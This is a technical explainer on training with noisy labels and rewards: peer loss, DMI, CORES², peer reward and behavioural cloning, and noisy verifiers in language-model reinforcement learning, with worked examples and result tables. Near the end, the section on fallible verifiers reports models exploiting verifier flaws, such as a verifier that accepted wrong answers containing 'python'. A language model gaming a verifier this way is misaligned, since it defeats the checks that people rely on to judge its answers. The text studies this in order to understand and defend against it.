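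Taking logarithms turns the last factor into an additive constant, which doesn't affect training. The first equation requires conditional independence, and T must have a nonzero determinant. A classifier that always answers "benign" fills only one row of U, so U's determinant is zero. For the perfect classifier, the determinant is 0.09 on the true labels and 0.009 on the annotator's labels.

Standard mutual information also gives a constant classifier zero, but label noise can change how it ranks other classifiers. In a counterexample by Xu and colleagues, the first of two classifiers scores higher on clean labels (0.0242 versus 0.0224) but lower on noisy ones (0.00321 versus 0.00323). *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise* (Wei and Liu, 2020) later found that a wider family of information measures is robust to label noise even when the noise rates are unknown, and proposed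 fixes for measures that may not be robust.

With two classes, DMI and peer loss measure the same thing. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix of joint probabilities equals the entry for two positive answers in Δ, the matrix behind correlated agreement. In the driving example, the correct classifier has a peer loss of −0.15 and a determinant of 0.075, half that size. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the same decision rule for DMI, which compares an input's chance of being positive with the overall share of positives. DMI therefore has the same difficulty with unequal classes as peer loss. The rule also drives every output to 0% or 100%, so the outputs don't measure how likely the classifier is to be right.

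The two losses treat class names differently. DMI uses the absolute value of the determinant, so a perfect classifier and one that swaps "yes" and "no" have the same loss. It can extract information from labels whose noise rates sum to more than 1, but it can't determine which class is which. Xu and colleagues first train the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, which presumably matches the classes to the right names in most cases. Peer loss keeps the sign and assumes that the noise rates sum to less than 1.

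With more than two classes, DMI allows more kinds of noise than peer loss. It requires only that the noise matrix be invertible, while Liu and Guo's proof for many classes assumes that the chance of being mislabelled as class j is the same whatever the true class. However, estimating the matrix takes data, since it has 10,000 entries with 100 classes, and Xu and colleagues estimated theirs from batches of 128 or 256 examples. Liu and Guo object that the amount of data required is unclear and argue that peer loss is easier to optimise.

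Xu and colleagues also point out that the true class may not be the only variable given which the labels are independent of the inputs. Suppose an annotator labels growths only by whether they look dark, and makes random recording errors. Given darkness, the label carries no further information about the image, so darkness satisfies the assumption just as malignancy would. The loss favours whichever variable carries more information about the labels. No algorithm can determine from the images and labels alone which variable is the true class.

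### Tests with random label errors

Liu and Guo trained a small two-layer network on ten datasets from the UCI repository, a collection of mostly small data tables, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They flipped training labels at chosen rates and measured accuracy on true labels. In the selection below, the corrected loss is the method of Natarajan and colleagues, which was given the true noise rates.

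| Dataset | e−, e+ | Classes balanced | Peer loss | Corrected loss | DMI | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.4, 0.4 | Yes | 81.9% | 75.4% | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Waveform | 0.2, 0.4 | Yes | 88.1% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.4, 0.4 | Yes | 71.9% | 64.5% | 63.7% | 55.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.4, 0.4 | No | 65.1% | 68.5% | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| Image | 0.2, 0.4 | Yes | 83.6% | 86.2% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
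| Image | 0.2, 0.4 | No | 67.2% | 75.5% | 86.0% | 59.9% |

Peer loss often beats the corrected loss despite using less information. It does worse on Image, by a wide margin when the classes are unequal, and on the unbalanced version of Diabetes. The drops on unbalanced data fit the theory, because those runs required a tuned weight. DMI's 86.0% on unbalanced Image is harder to explain, since in theory DMI has the same problem with unequal classes.

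Liu and Guo's training curves suggest where peer loss's 19-point gain over cross-entropy on Splice comes from. The accuracy of ordinary training falls as the network fits the wrong labels, and peer loss prevents much of that fall. The gain can't come from a shift in the threshold. With both noise rates at 0.4, the supervisor labels positive inputs positive 60% of the time and labels negative inputs positive 40% of the time, so with enough data plain training would already give the right answers.

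The same applies to their test on CIFAR-10, where a changed label was equally likely to become any of the nine wrong classes. With 40% of labels changed, peer loss scored 83.81%, cross-entropy 82.09% and DMI 81.67%. With 20% changed, the scores were 87.72%, 86.67% and 85.11%. The gains were small because even at 40% noise the correct label was still by far the most common for each kind of image, so the peer term had little to correct. Liu and Guo call these results preliminary.

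Lopsided noise is a better test of what these losses were built for. Xu and colleagues made a two-class dataset of 10% bags and 90% clothes from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing and accessories. They then relabelled a growing share of the bags as clothes. Once most bags had the wrong label, the network trained with cross-entropy collapsed to a constant output, labelling every image as clothes. The network trained with DMI still distinguished the two classes. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, DMI reached 72.46% accuracy and cross-entropy 68.94%.

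### Noise that depends on the input

Suppose that when braking is called for, the older driving agent brakes 70% of the time in clear weather and 10% of the time in fog, and that half of these situations are foggy. It still brakes in 40% of the situations that call for it, in 10% of the others and in 25% overall. The average noise rates are the same as before, but a learner trained with peer loss now fails to brake in fog, because the agent's 10% braking rate there is below its overall rate of 25%. No other weight on the peer term helps, because the agent's recorded braking rate is the same in fog as in situations where braking is wrong.

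Not all input-dependent noise does this damage. If the agent braked correctly 50% of the time in clear weather and 30% in fog, both rates would exceed 25% and the learner would brake in both. For inputs with a definite true class and ξ = 1, peer loss requires every positive input to receive positive labels more often than average, and every negative input less often. That condition is weaker than the one in Lemma 2, but checking it requires knowing the true classes.

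Input-dependent errors are common in practice. *From Noisy Historical Maps to Time-Series Oil Palm Mapping Without Annotation* (2026) uses the DMI loss to train a network that maps oil palm plantations in Malaysia and Indonesia. The labels come from maps with 100-metre resolution, while the satellite images and the network's output have 10-metre resolution. Errors from this mismatch probably cluster along plantation edges, where one coarse square covers both palms and other land. The theory behind the DMI loss doesn't cover errors that depend on the input in this way.

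Even with uniform noise, the guarantee for peer loss may fail if a network memorises its training labels. Liu (2021) calls this the memorisation paradox in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*. The proofs assume that, given the true class, a prediction carries no information about the noisy label. A network that has memorised the labels violates this assumption on the training data. As with the four memorised actions in Wang and colleagues' toy case, an exact copy of the noisy labels still scores best. In the driving example, its peer loss on the training data is −0.375, compared with −0.15 for the correct classifier. Any resistance to overfitting must therefore come from how networks train.

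Liu also examines how the number of similar examples affects the result. Suppose that both noise rates are 30%, the classes are balanced and the network gives the same output for near-identical inputs. Peer loss then pushes that output towards full confidence in the majority label, while a network that memorises gives each answer in proportion to how often it appears among the labels. With three copies of an input, the chance that exactly two labels are wrong is 19%. The network trained with peer loss would then always give the wrong answer, while the memorising network would be right a third of the time. With 25 copies, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about 2%.

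Liu proves more generally that peer loss very probably improves on memorising for frequent inputs, but has a substantial chance of doing worse for rare ones. The average error can still be lower for rare inputs. Even with three copies, following the majority gives an average error of 21.6%, compared with 30% for memorising. The greater danger is that rare inputs may also be harder to label. If 60% of the labels for some input are wrong, the majority of 25 copies is wrong about 85% of the time, and more copies make this more likely.

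### The confidence regulariser

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, modified peer loss to handle noise of this kind. Instead of sampling a mismatched pair, they calculate the peer term's average directly. Their loss for one example is

ℓ(f(x), ỹ) − ξ × Σ qⱼ ℓ(f(x), j),

where the sum runs over the classes and qⱼ is the share of noisy labels in class j. They call the weight β and the subtracted part a *confidence regulariser*. In expectation the loss equals peer loss, because the random draw picks every input equally often and pairs it with labels in these proportions. Replacing the draw with its average removes the extra randomness from sampling.

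The driving example shows why they chose the name. With cross-entropy and ξ = 0, the best output for a truly positive input is a 40% probability of "yes", the same as the noisy labels. With a positive weight it becomes

(0.40 − 0.25ξ)/(1 − ξ),

which is 50% at ξ = 0.4, 55% at ξ = 0.5 and 100% at ξ = 0.8. The peer term thus exaggerates the difference between an input's labels and the average until the classifier is certain. Cheng and colleagues argue that this discourages memorising, because a network that fits wrong labels usually becomes less confident. They add a tiny constant inside the logarithm to keep the loss finite.

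Minimising the regularised loss on noisy labels is provably equivalent to minimising cross-entropy on clean ones, provided ξ falls within a certain range. For each input and each wrong class, ξ must be at least the chance of that wrong label divided by the class's share of all labels, so the most misleading inputs mainly determine the lower limit. The upper limit depends on differences in how common the labels are, and there is none if all labels are equally common.

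For ten classes, Cheng and colleagues suggest a weight of ξ = 2. If each class has 10% of the labels, this weight meets the lower limit only when no image has more than a 20% chance of receiving any particular wrong label. An image of a cat that annotators label as a dog 45% of the time would require ξ to be at least 4.5. Under extreme noise, the range of valid weights can be empty.

The proof also assumes that, for every input, the supervisor is more likely to give the correct label than any single wrong one. This assumption fails for the foggy road and for the original driving example, in which the supervisor labels positive inputs negative 60% of the time. The proof therefore extends to input-dependent noise by excluding the case where the peer term overturned the supervisor's most common answer.

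The regulariser is part of a method called CORES², which also filters the data during training. It keeps an example if the loss on the given label is below the average loss over all possible labels. A correctly labelled example always passes this test if the network gives the right class a better-than-chance probability. An extended version, CORES²*, then discards the labels of the rejected examples but still trains on their images, teaching the network to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy of it.

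Cheng and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR images with artificial noise that depended on the image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.16 | 75.16 | 44.64 | 25.29 |
| Co-teaching | 88.66 | 69.50 | 34.61 | 7.07 |
| JoCoR | 88.71 | 68.97 | 30.27 | 7.54 |
| DMI | 88.80 | 82.70 | 70.54 | 28.00 |
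| Peer loss | 89.33 | 81.09 | 73.73 | 33.61 |
| CORES² | 89.50 | 82.84 | 79.66 | 37.85 |
| CORES²* | 95.42 | 88.45 | 85.53 | 63.08 |

At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the first six methods are within about two points of one another. At 60%, JoCoR, which penalises disagreement, scores 14 points below ordinary training, while peer loss scores 29 points above ordinary training. JoCoR's result is consistent with its poor results on human labels, where the errors also follow patterns in the images. It is less clear why peer loss does so well, since its proof excludes this kind of noise. If the noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten classes, the peer term subtracts the same amount from each class, so the most common label for an image still ranks first. In that case, much of the gain probably comes from less memorising, as on Splice. Yang Liu co-wrote both the peer loss and CORES² papers, so the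 comparison isn't independent.

The margin is much smaller on Clothing1M, which has real label errors. CORES² scored 73.24%, DMI 72.46%, JoCoR 70.30% and cross-entropy 68.94%. Each figure is the method's best result on clean test data at any point in training, which a user without clean labels couldn't identify.

*A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) corrects the peer loss itself. When noise rates vary between inputs, the average noisy loss depends both on the average rates and on whether the rates are higher where the classifier's loss is more sensitive to the label. Covariance terms measure this second effect, and subtracting them makes peer loss unaffected by input-dependent noise. Calculating them exactly requires the best possible label for each input, so the method first estimates those labels. It tolerates some mistakes in the estimates, but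 it again depends on labels more reliable than the supervisor's.

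## Peer reward: reinforcement learning from noisy rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labels for the correct actions, and each action also affects which states it meets next. Wang and colleagues adapted peer loss to agents in a framework called PeerPL (peer policy learning). PeerPL treats any unreliable training signal as a second agent's report and subtracts a peer term computed on mismatched steps. The signal can be a noisy reward, an imperfect agent's demonstrations, or the actions of a partner that is also learning.

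When the signal is a reward, the supervisor is whatever reports it, such as a faulty sensor. Suppose that rewards take two values, r+ and r−. The noise rates e+ and e− keep their meaning, with r+ as the positive report and r− as the negative one. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives the noisy reward r̃(s, a) and learns from the *peer reward*

r̃(s, a) − ξ × r̃′,

where r̃′ is the noisy reward for a randomly chosen state and action.

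By Lemma 1, the average peer reward equals the true reward times (1 − e+ − e−), plus a constant, when ξ = 1 and the noise rates sum to less than 1. The noise cancels as it does in peer loss. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is (1 − e+ − e−)(r − p), where r is the true reward and p is the share of state–action pairs whose true reward is 1. The value of p does not depend on what the agent does.

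Wang and colleagues apply this result to Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state. The value is the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. Theorem A1 states that Q-learning with peer rewards converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

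Theorem A2 applies to a variant of Q-learning that can sample any state and action on demand. With peer reward, noise increases the number of samples it needs by a factor of at most the order of 1/(1 − e+ − e−)², which is 25 if both noise rates are 40%. The bound is of the same order for a correction that uses the noise rates, but peer reward doesn't require them.

### Why the noisy reward is already enough

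Neither theorem shows that the peer term is necessary. Wang and colleagues themselves show that the noisy reward without it averages

(1 − e+ − e−) × r + e−r+ + e+r−.

The last two terms are the same for every action, so the argument for convergence works just as well without the peer term.

Suppose the driving agent now earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and the reward sensor has the older agent's noise rates, e+ = 0.6 and e− = 0.1. The right action earns a noisy reward of 0.40 on average and the wrong one 0.10. If half of all state–action pairs are right, a random reward averages 0.25, and subtracting this gives average peer rewards of 0.15 and −0.15. The gap between the right and wrong actions is 0.30 for both the noisy reward and the peer reward. An agent trained on the noisy reward would learn to brake correctly, even though one that imitated demonstrations with the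 same noise rates would never brake.

The two cases differ because a noisy label misstates which action is right, while a noisy reward misstates whether the chosen action was good. When labels have unequal noise rates, their errors favour one action, and peer loss has to remove that advantage. Reward errors favour no action if their rates are the same for every action. If the sensor failed more often when the car braked, the errors would favour not braking, and subtracting a reward taken from a random step would not correct this.

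The random draw also adds variance. In the driving example, the noisy reward for the right action has a variance of 0.24. The peer term adds about 0.19 when ξ = 1, but less than 0.01 when ξ = 0.2.

With more than two reward levels, noise can change which action looks best, as *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out. Suppose a sensor reports a reward of 2 as 0 60% of the time and always reports a reward of 1 correctly. The better action then has an average reported reward of 0.8, and the worse one has an average of 1. Subtracting a constant from both doesn't correct the order. Wang and colleagues' version for several levels excludes this case by assuming that the chance of misreporting a reward as a given level doesn't depend on the true level.

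### When a constant changes the best policy

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ), to every policy's total discounted reward, so the best policy stays the same. The convergence proof relies on this. But if episodes end at different times, the constant is added more times in longer ones, so the shift can change which policy is best.

CartPole, the main test of peer reward, is a task of this kind. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and an episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps. Suppose every step is truly worth +1 and the supervisor reports −1 for 10% of steps. The noisy reward then averages 0.8, both for the current step and for a randomly sampled one. With ξ = 0.2, each extra step is worth 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, so the agent still benefits from keeping the pole up. With ξ = 1, the weight used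 in the theory, each extra step is worth nothing. With a larger weight, each extra step has negative value, so the agent would do best to drop the pole immediately.

The noisy reward can cause the same problem through its own constant, e−r+ + e+r−. This constant is zero in Wang and colleagues' CartPole experiments, which use rewards of +1 and −1 and equal noise rates. The noisy reward in those experiments is, on average, the true reward multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the common noise rate, so only the peer term introduces a shift.

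*Policy-gradient* methods don't estimate a value for each action. They change the policy directly, raising the log-probability of an action in proportion to the total reward that followed it, called the return. The peer version replaces the return qᵢ with qᵢ − ξqₖ, where qₖ is the return from another randomly chosen step. Researchers already subtract a similar quantity, called a *baseline*. If the baseline doesn't depend on the action, its average contribution to the update is proportional to

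Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇Σ π(a) = 0,

because the action probabilities π(a) always sum to 1. The peer term is therefore a random baseline. An average return makes a better baseline because it can reduce the variance of the updates, while a single random return adds variance of its own. The independence is only approximate here, since a return from later in the same episode can depend on the earlier action.

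### Lower bias and broken ties

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy reward is already a linear function of the true one, but give two reasons for subtracting the peer term anyway. First, they argue that this leaves a smaller constant relative to the true reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and both noise rates at 40%, the noisy reward averages 0.2 × (r + 2), where r is the true reward, so the constant 2 is twice the largest true reward. With ξ = 1, the peer term replaces the 2 with a constant between −1 and 0. A neural network might well learn more easily from such rewards.

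This benefit depends on the size of the rewards and on the weight. With ξ = 0.2, the constant in the same example falls only from 2 to between 1.4 and 1.6. With rewards of +1 and −1 and equal noise rates, the constant starts at zero and the peer term can only make it larger, so lower bias can't explain the gains on CartPole.

Their second argument is that the random draw breaks ties. In one test, a program received two noisy rewards from each of two states and had to identify the better state. Over 10,000 trials, average noisy rewards gave the right answer in 54.6% of cases, a tie in 5.6% and the wrong answer in 39.8%. With peer rewards, the figures were 58.0%, 0.3% and 41.7%. Settling the original ties by coin toss would have given about 57.4% right answers, so the peer term did hardly any better.

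The changes in percentage points under other kinds of noise show the same pattern:

| Noise | Correct | Tie | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, limited to a range | +2.0 | −4.8 | +2.8 |
| Gaussian, rounded to set values | +6.2 | −12.6 | +6.4 |
| Random rewards with 40% flipped | +11.7 | −23.1 | +11.4 |

Breaking ties at random may encourage an agent to explore, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it adds no information about which state is better.

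### Results on CartPole

The CartPole experiments compared peer reward with the noisy reward and with a correction from *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), which estimates the noise rates and uses them to construct an unbiased reward. In this setting, the exact correction would divide the noisy reward by 1 − 2e. On average, the three rewards therefore differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

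Each agent trained for 10,000 steps. The table shows results for DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, with ξ = 0.2. Rewards are per-episode averages at the end of training, over ten random seeds. Agents trained on the true reward scored about 195.6.

| Noise rate | Noisy reward | Estimated-noise correction | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185.2 ± 15.6 | 183.9 ± 10.4 | 198.5 ± 2.3 |
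| 20% | 168.8 ± 13.6 | 165.1 ± 18.2 | 195.5 ± 9.1 |
| 30% | 177.1 ± 11.2 | 192.2 ± 10.9 | 174.1 ± 32.5 |
| 40% | 185.5 ± 10.9 | 179.2 ± 6.6 | 191.8 ± 8.5 |

Peer reward scored highest at three of the four noise rates but lowest at 30%, where results varied widely between seeds. The noisy reward did as well at 40% noise as at 10%, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences. With DQN, a simpler network, peer reward scored below the noisy reward at 10% and 20% noise and had the highest score only at 30%.

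The results for learning speed are more consistent. The number of steps was fixed, so an agent that learned sooner to keep the pole up had fewer, longer episodes. Agents trained with peer reward used the fewest episodes of the three methods at every noise rate, with both networks. At 10% noise, DDQN used 86.2 episodes with peer reward, 114.6 with the noisy reward and 101.2 with the true reward. Learning was faster with peer reward than with the true reward, which has no noise, so the peer term must do more than remove noise. Wang and colleagues suggest exploration, a more suitable reward scale or flaws in the true reward as possible explanations.

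A constant shift could account for this too. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that, for a neural network, shifting all rewards has the same effect as changing its initial value estimates. A downward shift makes those estimates too high, so the agent's chosen actions turn out worse than expected and it tries others. CartPole rewards are mostly positive, so the peer term shifts them down. *Reward Centering* (2024) found that subtracting a running average of past rewards greatly improved discounted learning in tasks without episodes, and *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reported average gains on simulated robots and Atari games. A running average provides a similar shift without the variance of a random draw. Subtracting a fixed number from CartPole rewards would test this explanation,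 but Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that test.

They also tested Pendulum, where the agent must hold a pendulum upright, after dividing its continuous rewards into 17 levels. Agents trained with peer reward learned the task at every noise level tested, while high noise impaired agents trained with the noisy reward. The peer term shifts Pendulum's rewards up because they are all zero or negative, so optimistic estimates can't explain the gain.

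The weight ξ also affects stability. In tests with DQN on CartPole, a fixed weight of 0.4 sped up early learning but hurt late training, especially at 10% noise. Lowering the weight steadily from 0.4 to 0.1 made training more stable. Wang and colleagues explain that a trained agent already acts sensibly, so a large penalty prevents it from agreeing with rewards that are mostly right. The theory also assumes a fixed source of random rewards, but the deep version draws them from the agent's recent experience, so the amount subtracted rises as the agent improves. This may also hurt late training.

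### Language models and fallible verifiers

Recent work on language models uses the same noise model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program or another model, called the *verifier*, checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Here e+ is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and e− is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and replaces each reward with

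(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the same number from every reward in the group doesn't change this result, so GRPO cancels a peer term that uses one random draw per group. Separate draws for each answer would only add noise. GRPO also cancels the constant in the noisy reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that subtracting the group mean leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − e+ − e−.

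According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model learns if this factor is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets steadily worse if it is negative. The size of the factor should affect only the speed of learning, but in practice the final accuracy can also fall. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

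Two teams have tried to correct the remaining error using estimated noise rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The *backward correction*, (r̃ − e−)/(1 − e+ − e−), equals the true reward on average. The *forward correction* weights accepted answers by e+ and rejected ones by e+ − 1. It needs only e+, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. They apply both corrections after GRPO's centring and scaling, which would otherwise cancel the backward correction.

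The forward weight is the noisy reward minus the constant 1 − e+. If the noise rates are fixed, it moves the model in the same average direction on each question as the uncorrected reward. Any gain must therefore come from the different baseline or from a change in how much each question counts. With a real rule-based verifier, the correction raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. The gain was much larger with artificial noise that depended on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered one model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

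*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also corrects the average reward, but then divides it by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. For a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction divides the centred reward by 1 − e+ − e−. Training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, so a larger reward signal has the same effect as a smaller penalty. With e− = 0.1 and e+ = 0.2, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 59.84% to 71.04%. The model reached only 65.69% with correct rewards, so noise removal can't fully explain the gain.

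With real reward models, the largest gain was from 52.52% to 59.21%. Estimating the noise rates required labelled answers for 20% of the training data. The smaller gains are uncertain. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that correcting only the average reward leaves a GRPO update unchanged, yet in one of their tests this correction lowered accuracy from 76.47% to 72.82%. Two runs that should have been equivalent therefore differed by over three points, more than most of the gains with real reward models.

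These corrections again assume conditional independence, meaning that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is optimistic about random errors but notes that model-based verifiers don't meet this assumption. Wrong reference answers don't meet it either, because they reward the same mistake every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the reference answers had little effect, but some models got clearly worse at 50%.

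Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some training data described as entirely wrong contained correct answers. After they removed the correct answers, training on wrong answers gave results 8–10% worse than training on clean data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction didn't help with such errors even when it used the true noise rates.

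Errors do the most damage when the model can trigger them deliberately. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a verifier's overall error rate doesn't predict the result in such cases. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the paper's arithmetic experiments, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Some systematic errors don't spread like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the share of these wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of three model families.

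Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this kind of training generally doesn't provide enough information to detect wrongly accepted answers. A peer term reuses the same rewards, so it can't supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

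## Peer behavioural cloning: imitating an imperfect agent

*Behavioural cloning* is plain imitation from recordings, as in the driving example. The learner treats the action ã that the demonstrator took in each state s as a label, and training raises the average of log π(ã | s). The learner needs no reward and doesn't have to act during training. But once it acts, a mistake can take it into states the demonstrator never visited, where further mistakes are more likely.

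PeerBC, the imitation method in Wang and colleagues' framework, subtracts a peer term from this objective:

average of log π(ãᵢ | sᵢ) − ξ × average of log π(ãₖ | sⱼ),

where i is a recorded step and j and k are two more steps drawn at random. The policy loses score if, in state sⱼ, it gives a high probability to an action that the demonstrator took somewhere else. This is peer loss with cross-entropy, using states as inputs and actions as labels.

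The peer term in PeerBC contains the policy's own probabilities, so it changes which policy is best, whereas in reinforcement learning it mostly shifted the reward by a constant. Its gradient also doesn't average to zero as a policy-gradient baseline's does, because the term weights each action's gradient by how often the demonstrator takes that action overall, not by the policy's probability of taking it.

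### How the peer term sharpens a policy

Let P(a | s) be the share of the demonstrator's choices in state s that are action a, and P(a) the share over all states. Averaged over the random draws, the objective for one state is

Σ w(a) log π(a | s), where w(a) = P(a | s) − ξP(a).

The weights w(a) add up to 1 − ξ. If they are all positive, the best policy is proportional to them, as with the confidence regulariser:

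π(a | s) = [P(a | s) − ξP(a)] / (1 − ξ).

Suppose that in some state the demonstrator moves left 60% of the time and right 40%, and that both actions are equally common overall. Plain cloning reproduces the 60/40 split. With ξ = 0.2 the best policy is 62.5/37.5, and with ξ = 0.5 it is 70/30, because (0.60 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.70. At ξ = 0.8 the weight for moving right reaches zero, and the policy always moves left.

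If left is correct and the demonstrator moves right only by mistake, a weight of 0.8 removes the mistakes completely. But a demonstrator that mixes the two moves on purpose, for example to stay unpredictable to an opponent, would produce recordings that look the same, and the same weight would then remove a useful part of its strategy.

Unequal action rates can also change how the policy ranks the actions. If the demonstrator moves left 55% of the time in this state but 70% of the time overall, the policy with ξ = 0.5 moves left only 40% of the time. This helps if the demonstrator's errors favour left, but hurts if left is the correct move more often than right.

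With equal rates, the peer term is equivalent to *label smoothing* with its sign reversed. Label smoothing mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the classes, giving the label a weight of 1 − r and the uniform distribution a weight of r. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) study negative values of r, which exaggerate the label instead of softening it. They prove that when noisy labels are equally common, peer loss with ξ = 1 corresponds to r approaching minus infinity. For smaller weights, the formula above gives r = −ξ/(1 − ξ), so ξ = 0.5 corresponds to r = −1 and ξ = 0.8 to r = −4. If smoothing doesn't help on clean labels, their formula for the best r at a 40% error rate also gives −4, which matches the weight of ξ = 0.8 that turned 60/40 into 100/0.

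### An objective with no maximum

Above ξ = 0.8, the weight for moving right in the example is negative. As the probability of moving right approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective rises without limit and has no maximum.

A network produces a raw score z(a) for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. In terms of these scores, the objective for one state is

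Σ w(a)z(a) − (1 − ξ) log Σ exp z(a).

For ξ below 1 this function is concave, so gradient ascent on the scores can't get stuck at a false maximum, though gradient ascent on the network's parameters still might. At ξ = 1 the second part disappears, and each score changes at a constant rate proportional to P(a | s) − P(a) throughout training, however confident the policy already is. For ξ above 1 the function is convex, and the outcome can depend on the starting policy. With ξ = 1.5 in the 60/40 state, a policy that starts by moving left less than 30% of the time ends up always moving right.

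The theory for balanced actions uses a weight of ξ = 1. At that weight, the log-probability objective has no maximum in any state where the demonstrator chooses actions at different rates than it does overall.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments with negative smoothing, the training loss reached large negative values. On a small dataset with 10% of labels flipped, the loss was 0.198 at r = −0.25, the rate that suits this amount of noise. It was −28 at r = −0.67 and about −61,900 at r = −1.5. These rates correspond to peer-term weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

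On a finite set of recordings, any positive weight can have this effect. If a state occurs only once, the actions not taken there have P(a | s) = 0 in the data, so their weights are −ξP(a). A network that can distinguish this state from the others can raise the objective without limit by driving the probabilities of those actions to zero. Game images rarely repeat exactly, so most recorded states may occur only once. With a small weight such as 0.2, the sharpening can therefore be much stronger than the formula implies.

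Wang and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to each probability inside the peer term to keep the term from becoming too large. Since ln(10⁻⁸) ≈ −18.4, a mismatched pair can raise the objective by at most 18.4ξ. In the 60/40 state with ξ = 1, the objective then has a maximum where the probability of moving right is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The policy is still practically deterministic, and the added constant determines how close to zero that probability gets.

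### Memorising still scores highest

Wang and colleagues present PeerBC as a way to stop a policy from overfitting to weak demonstrations. But in their toy example, where the recorded actions are 1, 1, 1, 0, a policy that copies them exactly still scores highest. The score uses matches instead of log-probabilities, so each state can be checked separately.

| Recorded action | Policy's action | Match, same state | Average match, random state | Score |
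|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Copying the recorded action gives the higher score in every state. If action 1 was always correct and the demonstrator slipped once, the correct policy scores 0 and an exact copy of the demonstrator scores 0.375. Half of that 0.375 comes from copying the slip, because the rarer action has the smaller deduction.

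The same holds for any dataset in which each state occurs once and the weight ξ is at most 1. Copying the recorded action a scores 1 − ξP(a), which is at least 0, while choosing another action b scores −ξP(b), which is at most 0. In the toy example, copying is best until the weight exceeds 2. Beyond that, the best policy is to choose 0 in all four states, and no positive weight makes "always 1" the best policy.

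The peer term can therefore correct a slip only if the network treats similar states alike, so that the demonstrator's other choices in those states outweigh the slip. As in Liu's analysis of peer loss, this works better for common states than for rare ones. It does not work for a large network that can distinguish all the states, and in the log-probability version the peer term makes such a network more likely to memorise.

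### The error bound and its missing term

Theorem 1 covers tasks with two actions and a demonstrator whose noise rates are the same in every state. It uses the 0–1 loss, and the correct action in each state is deterministic. If e+ + e− is below 1, the theorem bounds the share of states in which the learned policy is wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share is at most

(1 + ξ)/(1 − e+ − e−) × √(2 log(2/δ)/N),

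where N is the number of recorded steps. With both noise rates at 10%, ξ = 1, δ = 5% and 10,000 steps, the bound is 6.8%.

The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over N independent samples is likely to be from its true value. Wang and colleagues apply it to the loss of a single policy. They then compare the learned policy with the best one by taking the largest gap between average and true loss over all policies, but they still use the bound for a single policy. This is invalid because training chooses the policy after seeing the data, and with enough candidates, one probably fits the recordings well by luck.

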